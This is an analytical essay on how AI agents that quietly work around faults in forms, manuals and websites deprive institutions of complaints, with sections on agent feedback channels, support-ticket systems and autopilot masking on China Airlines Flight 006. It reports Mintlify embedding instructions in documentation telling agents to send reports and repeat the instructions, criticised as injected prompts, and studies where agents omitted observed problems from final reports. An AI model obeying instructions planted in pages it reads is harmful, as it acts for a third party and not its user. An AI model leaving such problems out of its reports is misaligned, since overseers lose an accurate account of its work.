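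Some complaints seek a remedy for one person and also reveal a problem that affects others. A tenant who complains about damp wants a dry flat, but the complaint may also alert the landlord to a leaking roof over four other flats. An agent can't work around damp, so tenants will go on noticing it. In Boston, reports rose by 33% after the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. People still had to drive over a pothole before they reported it through the app. Easier reporting can therefore produce more reports that help other people, as long as the people who could send them still encounter the fault.

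The surges are therefore weak evidence of whether people still report faults in forms, manuals and websites. An office could receive twice as many complaints as before but none about the faults that its users' agents work around. Managers who look only at the total may conclude that people are more willing than ever to report problems.

### Whom effort kept out

Before AI, writing a complaint took enough effort to discourage many people. Schmitz and colleagues draw on the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who argued in 1982 that such obstacles can be useful. If applying for help is tedious, people who would gain little from it tend not to bother, so more of the help goes to people who need it. An application is therefore some evidence that the person needs help.

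An example with invented figures shows how AI weakens this screen. Suppose a successful claim brings £500. A hundred people have strong claims, each with a 60% chance of success, and a thousand have weak claims, each with a 5% chance. A strong claim is then worth £300 on average and a weak one £25. If writing a claim takes effort that people value at £50, only the hundred with strong claims apply, and about 60 succeed. If AI reduces the effort to the equivalent of £5, all 1,100 apply and about 110 succeed, so the success rate falls from 60% to 10%.

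But the screen also keeps out some people with strong claims. Suppose that 40 of the hundred strong claimants are ill or struggle with official language, and that writing a claim costs each of them the equivalent of £400. Without AI they don't claim, although on average 24 of them would have won. With AI they do, but so do the thousand weak claimants. The office's staff mostly notice that a far smaller share of claims now succeeds, and they may never learn that those 24 people now get justice.

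Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* describes two social housing tenants who had been disadvantaged by such a screen. They could not afford lawyers, and they used AI legal software to win an appeal against their housing association. Schmitz and colleagues note that friction deters poorer people and those with weaker digital skills most. Freedman (2026) observes in *Drowning in slop* that governments often make their processes hard to use on purpose to limit demand. An office that expected most eligible people never to apply will regard a rise in valid claims as a crisis.

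The share of new complainants with valid cases probably varies widely. In the German social courts, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of success had improved, but if those chances stayed the same, 55% more cases would eventually mean 55% more wins. The Housing Ombudsman's figures and the credit bureaus' corrections also suggest that many additional complaints are valid, whatever prompted them. By contrast, most of the additional complaints to the curl bounty in 2025 were not valid.

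Requiring effort is a poor way to filter fault reports in any case, because it selects people by how much they stand to gain themselves. In a claim for money, that gain is at least connected to the strength of the claim, but most of the benefit of a fault report goes to strangers, and the person who can describe the fault exactly may have nothing to gain from a repair. A demanding form would probably have kept out the vague request that led PostgreSQL's developers to the mistake in their example query.

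### Learning from too many letters

An institution learns from complaints only if somebody reads them, and that gets harder as letters become longer and more numerous, even if every letter is honest. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month for reading. It used to receive 400 letters that took 15 minutes each, so staff could read them all, including 20 that each described a different fault in its forms. Then AI doubles both the number of letters and the time each one takes, so reading them all would take 400 hours. If there are still 20 fault reports and staff read a quarter of the letters at random, they will find about five of the reports. If staff instead read everything in order, the backlog grows by 300 hours every month and they reach the fault reports later and later.

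Long fault reports do more harm than it may seem, because the useful part is usually short, as it was in the report about `HH`. A chatbot with the same information might add a history of the problem and a page on the organisation's legal duties, and staff would have to search all of it for the line that matters.

When a complaint took an evening to write, a hundred complaints about one problem meant that about a hundred people cared enough to spend an evening on it. A hundred AI-written complaints might come from a hundred people, from one determined person or from a firm working through its list of customers. In 2025, companies returned about 302,200 complaints to the CFPB as duplicates, which the agency leaves out of its totals. The agency concluded that it could not rely on complaints to show actual market conditions until it solved its problems with the system. Each complaint could still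 lead to a correction for one consumer, but the total had become a poor guide to how many consumers had a problem. New York's parks department would have similar trouble if AI let one household send 30 reports about a tree, because the department gave priority to problems with more reports.

Invented references also waste time. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* points out that many people trust a chatbot to write a perfect complaint and forget that it can cite sources that are irrelevant or don't exist. A vague grievance is easy to recognise, but someone has to look up a reference to a particular rule. A false reference can also make an honest complaint less credible. If a tenant's letter about a real leak cites a court case that never happened, a busy official may stop reading before reaching the leak.

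Even so, the extra letters can contain new information. More of them come from people who seldom complained before, and earlier evidence from New York showed how badly complaints represented some neighbourhoods. An AI-written letter may also include dates, reference numbers and a clear order of events that its sender would otherwise have left out. Whether the institution benefits depends largely on how well it can sort what it receives. In 21 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded by introducing AI tools, mostly for one step such as summarising public comments or detecting forged medical certificates.

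### How institutions keep the flood out

Adding friction is quicker than building new systems. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had already made requests harder or less convenient to send. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to be enough to stop most floods. They see little danger of services collapsing and worry more about who will lose access.

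People who report faults for the benefit of others are likely to be among the first to give up when complaining becomes harder, because they don't expect to win anything. A barrier high enough to discourage people seeking money will discourage almost all of them. Someone with a strong claim for £500 will readily pay a £10 fee, but few people would pay £10 to tell a council that its website has a broken page. An identity check or a compulsory appointment has a similar effect.

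The CFPB's changes show that such barriers can extend well beyond the problem that prompted them. Since February 2026, people have had to read warning notices telling them to dispute a credit-report error with the credit bureau first. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) objected that the notices also appear to people who want to complain about a mortgage or a debt collector. The agency later began to require both an email address and a mobile phone number to create an online account. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* argued that this makes it harder to get help. The check will be more difficult for someone who shares a phone or often changes numbers than for a credit-repair firm with an office and staff.

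In August the CFPB also announced that it would stop publishing the text of consumers' complaints. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency's stated reason was the one-sidedness of the complaints, not AI. Companies will still receive the complaints, but outsiders will no longer be able to read them and notice a problem that a company has chosen to ignore.

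A word limit does much less damage to fault reports, because someone who has found a wrong date on a form needs only a sentence to report it. The limit would prevent a 4,000-page submission, but it would not reduce the number of messages, and a limit that suits fault reports could be unfair to a person with a complicated benefits case. Fees and limits on how often a person can write may reduce the number of messages, but they do nothing about their length.

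curl's response was better aimed. Ending the bounty reduced what a worthless report could earn, and people could still report a flaw free of charge. Someone who only wanted the flaw fixed lost nothing, although skilled researchers who relied on the payments had less reason to examine curl. A benefits office can't copy this, because it can hardly stop paying benefits to discourage appeals. It could, however, keep fault reports apart from claims, with a short, free form for telling it that a page or a letter is wrong. Nobody can win money through PostgreSQL's "Submit correction" form, so there is little reason to flood it.

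## Signals that could replace complaints

PostgreSQL's correction form works only if a reader notices a mistake and bothers to report it. When an agent hits the mistake instead, its trace records most of what the reader would have written, such as the error message and the change that worked around it. Such traces bear on the argument's fifth premise, that nothing has replaced the lost signals. Possible replacements include the provider's own logs, reports that agents file, usage data that AI companies hold, and systems that turn support tickets into corrections.

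### What a trace holds

Tucker and Edmondson had to watch nurses at work to count the problems they ran into, but *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* recovered 2,034 failures from the stored transcripts of 557 coding sessions. These were failing tests, failed builds and tool errors. The transcripts also showed what the agent did next. It read code after 31% of the failures, tried the same thing again after 20% and read documentation after 5%. It turned first to the user after only nine, or 0.4%.

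A trace can also contain an observation that the agent leaves out of its report. In the aghub project, Mehtiyev and colleagues found that Haiku often noted while working that the folders did not match the instruction file's description. Only one final report mentioned the mismatch.

To find faults in these records, a maintainer has to separate problems they could repair from the agent's own mistakes. A failing test often just means that the agent's new code is wrong. Comparing sessions helps, because an agent's mistakes vary from task to task, while an outdated command tends to fail the same way every time. Pyflow's command would still be hard to find, because the computer often reported that it had succeeded.

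The 557 sessions came in four incompatible formats. One family of agents did nearly all its file work through typed commands, so these agents appeared never to open documentation until the researchers wrote software to interpret those commands. The researchers did not try to infer why an agent opened a file, because a log of actions doesn't record purposes.

### The provider's own logs

The provider can't access most traces, but its web server can log every request it receives, including the page requested, the name the visiting program gave and whether the server could supply the page. Suppose a council moves a form and forgets to update the link in its guide. An agent that follows the old link gets an error, searches for the form and finds it. If 300 agents do the same, the log contains 300 failed requests for the old address, although nobody has complained. The log records these failures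 whether or not anyone is willing to write in. Complaints depend on that willingness, which made them an uneven guide to conditions in New York.

A server log is much less useful when the page loads properly but its content is wrong. PostgreSQL's server would have recorded a success every time it sent the page with the wrong `HH`.

Agents leave less detailed records than people do. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, set up a documentation site and asked nine coding agents and six AI assistants to fetch its documentation. Nine of the 15 made a single request, and none made more than four. A person would have clicked through several pages, scrolled and searched, and site owners can often tell from such behaviour that a reader is lost. Most of the coding agents also identified themselves by a generic name. Claude Code appeared in the log as `axios/1.8.4`, the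 name of a common tool for fetching web pages.

Site owners can identify some of the AI agents that visit their pages. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for others, announced in June that its analytics could recognise Claude Code (*Product updates*, 2026). But Borysenko points out that one visit by an AI company's crawler can replace visits by many readers, who then get the content from an assistant. In that case the site's log would not show how many people had relied on a faulty page.

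### Channels for agents to report faults

In 2026 several software companies gave agents a way to report problems directly. Kentico, which makes software for running websites, said that when an agent hits a problem, the signal "dies right there" unless a person notices and takes the time to report it.

Sanity, whose software manages website content, asks agents to report problems they meet. Johnsen, in *How to get product feedback from agents*, writes that more than 20,000 agents had made three million calls since December 2025 to the company's tool server, which lets outside agents use its product. Sanity could see which calls failed, but not whether an agent had got what it needed, so it added a tool called `give_feedback`. The agent describes what happened in up to 2,000 characters and can grade the problem "high" if it blocked the agent or "medium" if the agent found a workaround. Sanity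 is therefore asking about faults that usually go unreported because the agent worked around them.

Reports now come in every day, though Johnsen doesn't give a total. One concerned a tool whose expected input format Sanity had never fully documented. The agent described how to reproduce the problem and guessed the cause correctly. After similar reports over the next few days, Sanity documented the format and made the tool return an error in a case where it had only appeared to succeed. Agents' reports thus led to a repair without a user's complaint. But this is a single success, and the company describing it wants others to adopt the idea.

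Sanity also asks agents to explain the purpose of each call, which would fill one of the gaps in ordinary traces. The explanation is optional, but agents give one in 88% of calls.

Medusa, which makes software for online shops, has a similar tool. Juhl (2026), in *Two things every MCP author should add*, quotes the tool's instruction to agents to use it "instead of silently working around a problem". In one case, an agent building a subscription feature found that a check meant to refuse some requests was letting them through. According to Medusa's documentation, programmers could specify the protected pages with a pattern, but the software could not use such patterns, so the check never ran. The agent reported the cause and suggested a fix. Juhl gives no count of reports either, and neither company says how many turned out to be mistaken.

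False alarms and trivial reports could still become a burden. Sanity invites reports in its error messages only when something has failed unexpectedly. An agent that enters invalid data can usually correct itself on the next attempt, and Johnsen feared that inviting reports of such errors would overwhelm the team.

These channels reach only the agents that users have connected to them, and Mintlify's attempt to reach the rest caused a row. By default, the company had added reporting instructions to the text version of its customers' documentation pages. *Protocol vs. Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post by rtrvr.ai, which sells a rival product, reproduces the instructions, which told agents to send a report to a given address if a page was incorrect, outdated or confusing, and to repeat the instructions in any summary of the page. In April 2026 Sarah Wooders found them in a page copied for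 an agent and called them "literally self-replicating injected prompts". Mintlify's technology chief said the company was reverting the change.

The instructions could have produced useful reports, but they reached the agent the same way as the hidden commands that developers train models to distrust. Mintlify brought the feature back a few days later as an option that site owners had to turn on. Mintlify's *Collect page feedback from users and AI agents* describes a version in which the agent has to connect to the site's tool server before it can report anything, so an agent that only fetches a page from the web cannot send a report.

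That is safer, but it leaves out many of the agents whose reports would matter most. A programmer who uses Sanity every day may well connect an agent to Sanity's server, but hardly anyone would do so for the manual of an old database release that their agent opens once, or a council form they fill in once a year.

Agents can also share what they learn with each other. In June 2026, Stack Overflow launched a test version of an exchange where coding agents search for solutions, add their own and report whether other agents' answers worked (Stack Overflow, 2026). *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* describes how the exchange works and reports that the site's human users had voted the announcement down to a score of minus 48. InfoQ (2026) compares the exchange with cq, an open-source Mozilla project with a similar aim.

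Such an exchange could restore some of the indirect feedback that documentation teams once got from people's questions on Stack Overflow. It could also make faults last longer. Once one agent has posted that `HH` should be `HH24`, every other agent can get past the error immediately and has nothing to report. The manual's maintainers can correct it only if they read the exchange or somebody tells them about the error.

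### What AI companies could pass on

An AI company can see the same workaround in thousands of sessions. Bhat and Guo want the makers of coding assistants to share with documentation teams their data on retrieved pages and rejected code. They cite earlier work in which authors improved their documentation after seeing how people used it.

Rejections would mainly reveal pages with faults that agents fail to work around. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents in 1,000 sessions copy PostgreSQL's faulty example, get the error, change `HH` to `HH24` and finish the task. Developers accept the code in 970 sessions, the same proportion as for any other page. A documentation team that saw only rejections would see no sign of a fault, although all 1,000 agents had to correct the example. The AI company would also have to record how often agents change an example after copying it, and what they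 change it to.

Rejections can also make a sound page look faulty. A developer may reject working code because they have changed their mind, or an agent may have read five pages before writing bad code, so the rejection doesn't show which page was at fault. An unusually high rejection rate would still stand out over thousands of sessions, but over six it could easily be chance.

### One ticket, from question to correction

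Some providers already hold better evidence in their support queues. *Mind the Gap* describes a system at Amazon that compares the answers of an agent and a human engineer to the same customer. It works on the queue of a service for analysing experiments, such as showing two versions of a web page to different users. One ticket went through it as follows:

1. A user reported that a long-running analysis job had disappeared.
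2. An agent called TriAgent searched the documentation and drafted an answer for the engineer on duty. It suggested that an automated process had replaced the job or that the default view was hiding it. Both explanations were plausible, and both were wrong.
3. The engineer gave the real cause. A scheduled update had reset the computer in the middle of the job, and the restarted job then faced a time limit that the documentation did not mention.
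4. Another agent compared the two answers and added the missing time limit to a list of gaps in the documentation.
5. A third agent drafted a correction and checked it.
6. A person reviewed the draft before publication.

Over 43 days the system handled 499 tickets and found 92 gaps in the documentation. More than 90% involved missing information, as in this case, and only a few involved outdated or contradictory text. The researchers then had TriAgent use the corrected documentation to redo 35 tickets for which its first answer had been low-confidence. A panel of three language models rated the new answer better for 25 of them, and a human check gave nearly the same result.

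This is good evidence that the corrections contained what the original user had needed, but not that they helped the next user, because the researchers tested only the tickets that had led to the corrections. The system's records mark all 92 gaps as fixed, most of them in one batch at the end, but only seven have a labelled change in the documentation's history. An agent took less than five minutes to draft a correction, but nobody measured how long people spent reviewing the drafts.

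That review is probably still necessary. *DoGBench* (2026) tested agents on writing documentation for a product's users. In 36.0% of submissions, the agent explained a feature without checking how readers use it. In 30.1%, it edited the first plausible page and missed others that needed the same change.

The Amazon system also depends on a user to file the ticket and an engineer to answer it, and AI could remove both. If the user's agent had noticed that the job was missing and split it into shorter ones, nobody would have filed a ticket. If Amazon had let TriAgent reply without an engineer, the system would have had no correct answer to compare with the wrong one. A company that uses such a system to save on support staff could lose the corrections the system relies on.

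Providers can look for faults without waiting for users to report them. One of Amazon's agents invented questions to test the documentation and found six of the 92 gaps. Another component watched for code changes that could make the documentation outdated, but it covered only a limited list of software and found nothing during the trial. *MadAgents* (2026) describes a similar method, in which agents answer test questions and other agents revise the documentation that led to wrong answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises people who build tools for agents to have test agents write down their reasoning and feedback.

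A housing office could do the same with its own form by having an agent fill it in for 100 invented claimants every week and reading the traces. The office would own the traces, and they would contain nobody's private details. A test that pressed "back" would reveal the lost answers. But the office would find only the problems that its invented claimants ran into, and real claimants have more complicated lives.

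A correction to the documentation can be a workaround. After Amazon documented the time limit, users knew why their jobs stopped, but the jobs would still stop. The system sends product defects to the engineers responsible, who may or may not consider a time limit a defect. In an interview published by Mintlify, a member of the team that documents Claude Code describes sometimes fixing the product instead of documenting a way around the fault.

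### What a "resolved" conversation hides

A support chatbot's logs include questions too small for a formal complaint. Mintlify's customers can now have an agent review the questions readers ask a site's chatbot and draft changes to the documentation. A provider that uses its logs this way could learn more than it did from complaints.

Many managers will look at a simpler figure, the share of conversations the chatbot resolved. If a provider counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops writing, the figure includes customers who gave up, believed a wrong answer, or got a workaround.

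A chatbot's success rate can fall when the provider repairs a fault. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot has 1,000 conversations in a month and resolves 900 of them, including 150 in which it explained how to get past the same broken page. Once the office repairs the page, those 150 people have no reason to ask. The chatbot now resolves 750 of 850 conversations, so its success rate falls from 90% to 88%. The office would do better to count how many people ask about each page and try to reduce the largest counts.

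A correct answer can hide a fault in the documentation. *Mind the Gap* describes a user who asked whether a basic technical document was out of date, because it didn't mention a newer method. The user had already found two related documents and wanted to know how the three fitted together. TriAgent explained this correctly and with high confidence, and the system recorded that the documentation had no gap. The system recorded a gap only after the user wrote back to suggest a note in the first document, so that others would not have to go on "the same scavenger hunt". An agent then drafted the missing cross-reference.

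The second message made the difference, and the user sent it because the search had been so annoying that they wanted to spare other people from it. An agent could have read all three documents in seconds and given its user a clear answer, and the user would not have known that a search was needed.

### Who holds the record

Maintainers and their competitors could read what programmers asked on Stack Overflow, but much of the same information is now in private sessions with AI companies. Bhat and Guo warn that these companies may regard data on retrieved pages and rejected code as their own property. Developers may also object to sharing it, because each rejection comes from an individual coding session. Sharing the data would require an agreement on what the companies report, to whom and in how much detail, and nobody involved currently has the incentive or the means to negotiate one.

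| Party | What it could gain from sharing | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| User | Repairs, and fewer wasted steps | Privacy, or the secrecy of unfinished work |
| AI company | Agents that finish sooner and make fewer mistakes | An advantage over rivals, and some users' trust |
| Provider | Evidence of faults it could not see | Staff time, and the excuse that it didn't know |
| People without agents | Repairs | Little, since their own sessions are not in the data |

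If the AI company tells PostgreSQL about the faulty example, its rivals' agents get a correct manual too. Keeping the correction in a store that only its own agents can use would make them a little faster than the others, so a company that treats such knowledge as a selling point has a reason not to report the fault.

The existing reporting channels raise questions about privacy. Sanity attaches the user's identity to a report unless the agent connects in a way that doesn't reveal it. Medusa asks agents to report what the user is trying to build, inferring it from the conversation without asking the user, and to leave out secrets and personal information. Juhl says these descriptions feed into the company's product discussions, which is useful to Medusa but might surprise someone working on an unannounced product. A housing claimant would have more to worry about, since a session about a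 benefits form could include the claimant's income, health and family circumstances.

One common privacy protection is to publish only totals, and only for pages that enough people have used. With a minimum of 50 users, an AI company could safely report that agents often struggle with a popular page, but it would report nothing about a page with ten users. Little-used pages are the most likely to lose their only complaint when an agent works around a fault.

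For those pages, a report about the fault would work better than data about the session. A report such as "The example on this page fails with this error, and `HH24` works" reveals almost nothing about the user whose agent found the fault. The user could read and approve it in a few seconds.

Most of the new channels are also private, so they inform owners of faults without putting much pressure on them to act. On Mintlify, an agent's report goes to the site owner's dashboard, where the owner can mark it "Dismissed". If 500 agents report the same fault and the owner dismisses every report, nobody outside will know. A public list of reported problems would let other users see how long the owner has known about each one.

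### A form that works perfectly

All these replacements detect something that went wrong, such as a failed request, a repeated attempt or two answers that disagree. Suppose a council offers a grant for school meals that depends only on a family's income, but its form also asks for the immigration status of every adult at the address. The form works and the money arrives on time. An agent with access to the family's documents answers the immigration question in a second. Its trace contains a question and a valid answer, so a search through a million such traces would not find an error.

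A parent filling in the form by hand might stop at that question and wonder why the council wants to know. Some parents would complain, and others would give up, afraid of what the council might do with the answer. The server's log could show that unusually many people left the form at that question. If agents answer it, both the complaints and this pattern disappear, and parents may never learn that they have told the council about everyone in their home.

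An agent could help by comparing the form with the published rules and telling the parent that the grant doesn't seem to depend on immigration status. This would be useful if someone had copied the question from another form by mistake, but not if the council had deliberately adopted a rule requiring the answer, because the form and the rule would then agree.

An error message can show that a link is dead without anyone having an opinion about it, but the parent would be objecting to the rule itself. The council needs to know whether the people it serves think the rule's demand is wrong, and some residents may think it is right. A language model could write equally persuasive letters for and against the rule, so the council would learn little from either letter unless it expressed a person's actual view.

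Parents have to see the question before they can object to it. An agent could list the personal information it was about to hand over and wait for approval. Checking the list would take up a minute or so of the time the agent had saved the parent, and many people would soon approve such lists without reading them. They would be more likely to read a short warning about the one question that doesn't seem necessary for the grant.

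## Human oversight when automation hides decline

The council's managers may know as little about the problem with their form as the parents do, because nothing prompts them to read the questions. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of situation in automatic factories and aircraft long before AI agents existed. They found that automation can keep a system running so smoothly that the people supervising it don't notice a growing fault, and then aren't ready to take over when the automation reaches its limit.

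### Watching a machine that corrects itself

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify, then leave a person to watch the machine and step in if something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people struggle with this role. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. To step in, an operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

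A gradual breakdown is harder to spot than a sudden one because automatic control can "camouflage" it, correcting each small change so that no trend appears until it is too late to control. Suppose a window seal is slowly failing in a house with a thermostat. The room stays at 20°C because the boiler runs a little longer each week, so the problem shows up on the gas meter but not on the thermometer. On the coldest night of the year, the boiler runs constantly and still can't keep the room warm.

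Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should watch for unusual changes in what they control, and that they "should fail obviously".

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles when it lost power in its outer right engine. The remaining engines then pushed the plane to the right. A pilot would normally counter this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot couldn't use the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel, which works the panels on the wings that make a plane roll. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorder:

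1. At 10:11:10, after some turbulence, the automatic throttle began increasing power. Three engines responded, but the fourth stayed at low power. The autopilot turned the wheel left to compensate, by about 7° at 10:12:30.
2. At about 10:12:42 the fourth engine stopped completely. Within half a minute the autopilot had turned the wheel about 20° left, and the plane was still flying almost level.
3. At 10:13:43 the wheel reached 22.9°, as far as the autopilot could turn it. The plane was losing speed and began to roll slowly to the right.
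4. By 10:14:33 it had rolled 23° to the right. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed.
5. At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the plane had rolled 64° to the right.
6. In the next 33 seconds it fell more than 10,000 feet and rolled almost all the way round.

The captain couldn't tell which way up the plane was until it came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet. The captain then stabilised it at about 9,500 feet, and it landed safely in San Francisco with large parts of its tail missing. Two people were seriously injured.

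The crew knew that the engine had failed, but they didn't realise how much the autopilot was correcting for it. The control wheel was turning in front of the captain, but pilots don't normally include it when they check their instruments. The instrument that shows whether the wings are level gave little cause for concern until about 10:14, and by then the plane's heading had changed by only about 4°.

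The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but it gave the captain's distraction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew had more than three minutes to react, which the investigators considered ample. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews had restarted it and continued safely.

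Those crews had also reported the fault. Mechanics inspected the engine after each report and replaced several parts after the second, but the fault was still there on the next flight. They hadn't found the wear in the engine's main fuel control, which investigators later measured at about four thousandths of an inch.

### An autopilot that says nothing

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) includes Flight 006 as one of three cases. Norman, a cognitive scientist, wrote that the crew had too little time to respond once the autopilot reached its limit, a harsher judgement of the machine than the investigators made. Norman objected to the autopilot compensating without alerting anyone, but didn't want less automation.

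Norman asks readers to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the plane pulled harder to one side, the first officer would probably say something like, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The captain would then start looking for the cause, even if neither yet knew it.

A similar thing happened on a flight with a fuel leak, described in its captain's report of February 1987. A crew member mentioned that one tank's fuel gauge was falling when it shouldn't have been. The captain sent the crew member to look at the wing from the cabin window, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been quietly balancing the plane as it lost large amounts of fuel from one side. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the crew member responsible for the fuel gauges missed the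 turned wheel despite having read the report. Making information available is therefore not enough if nobody has a reason to look at it.

People can fail in the same way without automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod. Its captain may already have been unconscious or dead. The first officer had made the required calls during the approach and got no reply, but this captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever replied, so the silence didn't seem unusual. An office that seldom receives complaints about a form may likewise think nothing of another month without one.

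Norman suggests that designers leave out this kind of feedback partly because the automation works without it. He thought any competent programmer could add a warning about one known problem, such as a wheel turned too far. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that could detect when it was compensating more than usual, whatever the reason, and report it without becoming a nuisance.

An AI agent can write a sentence like the first officer's, but it usually can't see the trend as the first officer could. The autopilot on Flight 006 dealt with one growing problem from start to finish, while an agent that handles a form only once, and needs three attempts to submit it, can't know that last year's applicants needed one. A thousand agents could each treat their three attempts as ordinary bad luck, and only someone who compared their sessions over time would see the decline.

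### Running out of reserve

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call this kind of failure decompensation. At first an automatic response offsets a growing disturbance, and performance looks normal. Then the response reaches its limit and performance collapses, often before anyone has understood that it was close to that limit.

The remedy is to measure how much reserve remains. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) uses "saturation" for the extent to which current demands have used up a system's ability to respond to new ones. At 10:12:30 on Flight 006, the autopilot had used about 7° of the 22.9° it could turn the control wheel, or 31%. Roughly half a minute later it had used 87%, and by 10:13:43 it had used all of it. The wings had stayed within about 4° of level the whole time, so a warning based on the plane's angle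 would have come too late. A warning based on the wheel's position could have come about a minute before the steep roll began.

### A website that fails 40% of the time

An example with invented figures shows how AI agents could hide the same pattern. Each month, people use agents to try to submit a form on an office's website 10,000 times. At first, 2% of the attempts fail. The agents recover 99% of those failures by trying again or finding another route, so users see a failure in only 0.02% of attempts. Over two years, the office postpones repairs and the failure rate climbs to 40%, but the agents still recover 99% of failures. When the agents then become unavailable, users are exposed to the full 40% failure rate.

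| Stage | Attempts that fail at first | Failures agents recover | Failures users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 (2%) | 198 | 2 (0.02%) |
| A few months later | 300 (3%) | 297 | 3 (0.03%) |
| After two years | 4,000 (40%) | 3,960 | 40 (0.4%) |
| Agents unavailable | 4,000 (40%) | 0 | 4,000 (40%) |

A manager who watches only the last column sees a success rate of at least 99.6% until the day it drops to 60%.

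An alert analyst might notice that visible failures had risen from two a month to 40. But a visible failure rate of 0.4% would meet most offices' targets, and a smaller office could easily miss the rise. An office with 500 attempts a month would average only two visible failures a month even after two years, and in about one month in seven it would see none. Better agents could also hide the trend completely. If they had improved enough over the two years to recover 99.95% of failures, users would see a failure in 0.02% of attempts, the same as at the start.

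The manager would have seen the decline by tracking the share of attempts that fail at first, before an agent recovers them. That share also shows when the office can no longer manage without the agents. Suppose the office's helpline can rescue 300 failed applications a month. The office could then manage without the agents until the initial failure rate reaches 3%. Beyond that it depends on them, although at 3% users see a failure in only three attempts out of 10,000.

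The website's logs can supply this figure if each failure produces an error. Otherwise the office could run a simple program that submits 50 invented applications a day and tries each one only once. The office would expect one failure a day at the start and 20 a day after two years. An ordinary program is better than an agent here because it won't work around the fault.

Agents could become unavailable if the company that runs them has an outage or raises its prices, or if the office blocks automated visitors to limit a flood of requests. A block would remove help the office had come to depend on, and many people who then complained about the website would probably blame the block.

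### People who supervise agents

Some people supervise agents that work for many clients. Suppose an adviser at a housing charity oversees agents that file 200 claims a month. The adviser's screen lists 199 claims as submitted and one as failed, but it doesn't show that the average claim now takes five attempts. Anyone who checks only finished work can miss this decline, just as a captain who watches only the plane's angle can miss how hard the autopilot is working to hold it.

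The adviser could ask the agents how the work went, but their accounts may leave out the most useful part. In the experiments with outdated instructions, agents mentioned the outdated line in only about one in six encounters. The program that runs the agents is a more reliable source because it can count the attempts in each trace, whether or not the agent mentions them.

Checking every step isn't realistic either. Bainbridge points out that when a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information and decide faster than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and a result can look acceptable even if it took five attempts to produce.

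An agent's success also makes its supervisor less watchful. Norman later argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because people learn to expect it to do its job. An agent that recovers from 99% of failures would fit that description.

Over time, an organisation can also lose the people who understand the system its agents use. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skills. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to offices where agents do the work and a person monitors them. At the charity, an adviser who filled in the housing form by hand for ten years knows that pressing "back" erases the answers, but a successor who has only supervised agents may not. If the agents stop, the successor will lose time on every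 claim and may be unable to tell the housing office what is wrong.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The charity could have each adviser complete a few claims a month without an agent. This takes time, and the manager who approves the budget may see no need for it while everything seems to be going well. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

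Woods describes organisations that run critical digital services and "embrace" small failures, even at busy times, because these show where the limits of the system are. Afterwards the staff review what happened without assigning blame. A public office could do something similar by asking ten of its staff to complete its forms by hand one afternoon a month. This would help the office find faults without claimants having to suffer, including faults that no automatic test was designed to find, such as a question staff couldn't understand.

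### Those who still meet the fault

In the website example, everyone had an agent. If people without agents instead make 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly attempts, 400 of their attempts fail each month after two years. Of the other 9,000, 3,600 fail at first, but the agents recover all except 36. The office sees 436 failures, or 4.4% of attempts, and 92% of them happen to people without agents.

The office can best judge its website by looking separately at the people who use it without agents. Their failure rate is 40%, but the average across all users is 4.4%, which looks moderate. A manager might decide to get these people agents, which would help them but also remove the last group whose experience showed how well the website works.

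Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for counting faults, because many people who get bad service never complain. It is also unfair to use their difficulties as a warning system for everyone else. A simple test program would give the office that count without anyone losing an afternoon.

### When hiding a fault is good engineering

Engineers often hide faults on purpose. A 747 has four engines so that it can keep flying if one stops. Norman notes that accident rates fell as airlines introduced more automation. An agent that gets a sick person through a broken benefits form does something just as valuable, and it would be cruel to let the person struggle so that the office learns about the fault.

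But an agent can hide a fault from its user and still report it to whoever maintains the system. Many companies store data across several disks so that their files stay available if one disk fails. Users notice nothing, but the system alerts the person who has to replace the disk. Without that alert, another failure could destroy the files. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways was about operators who would have to take over. An agent can follow it by alerting the maintainer, without making its user's life harder.

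A hidden decline doesn't always end in collapse. The autopilot could turn the wheel only so far, but nobody knows the corresponding limit for AI agents, and it has moved as models have improved. A website could get worse for years and still be usable by agents. The damage would then be extra work for agents and trouble for people without them.

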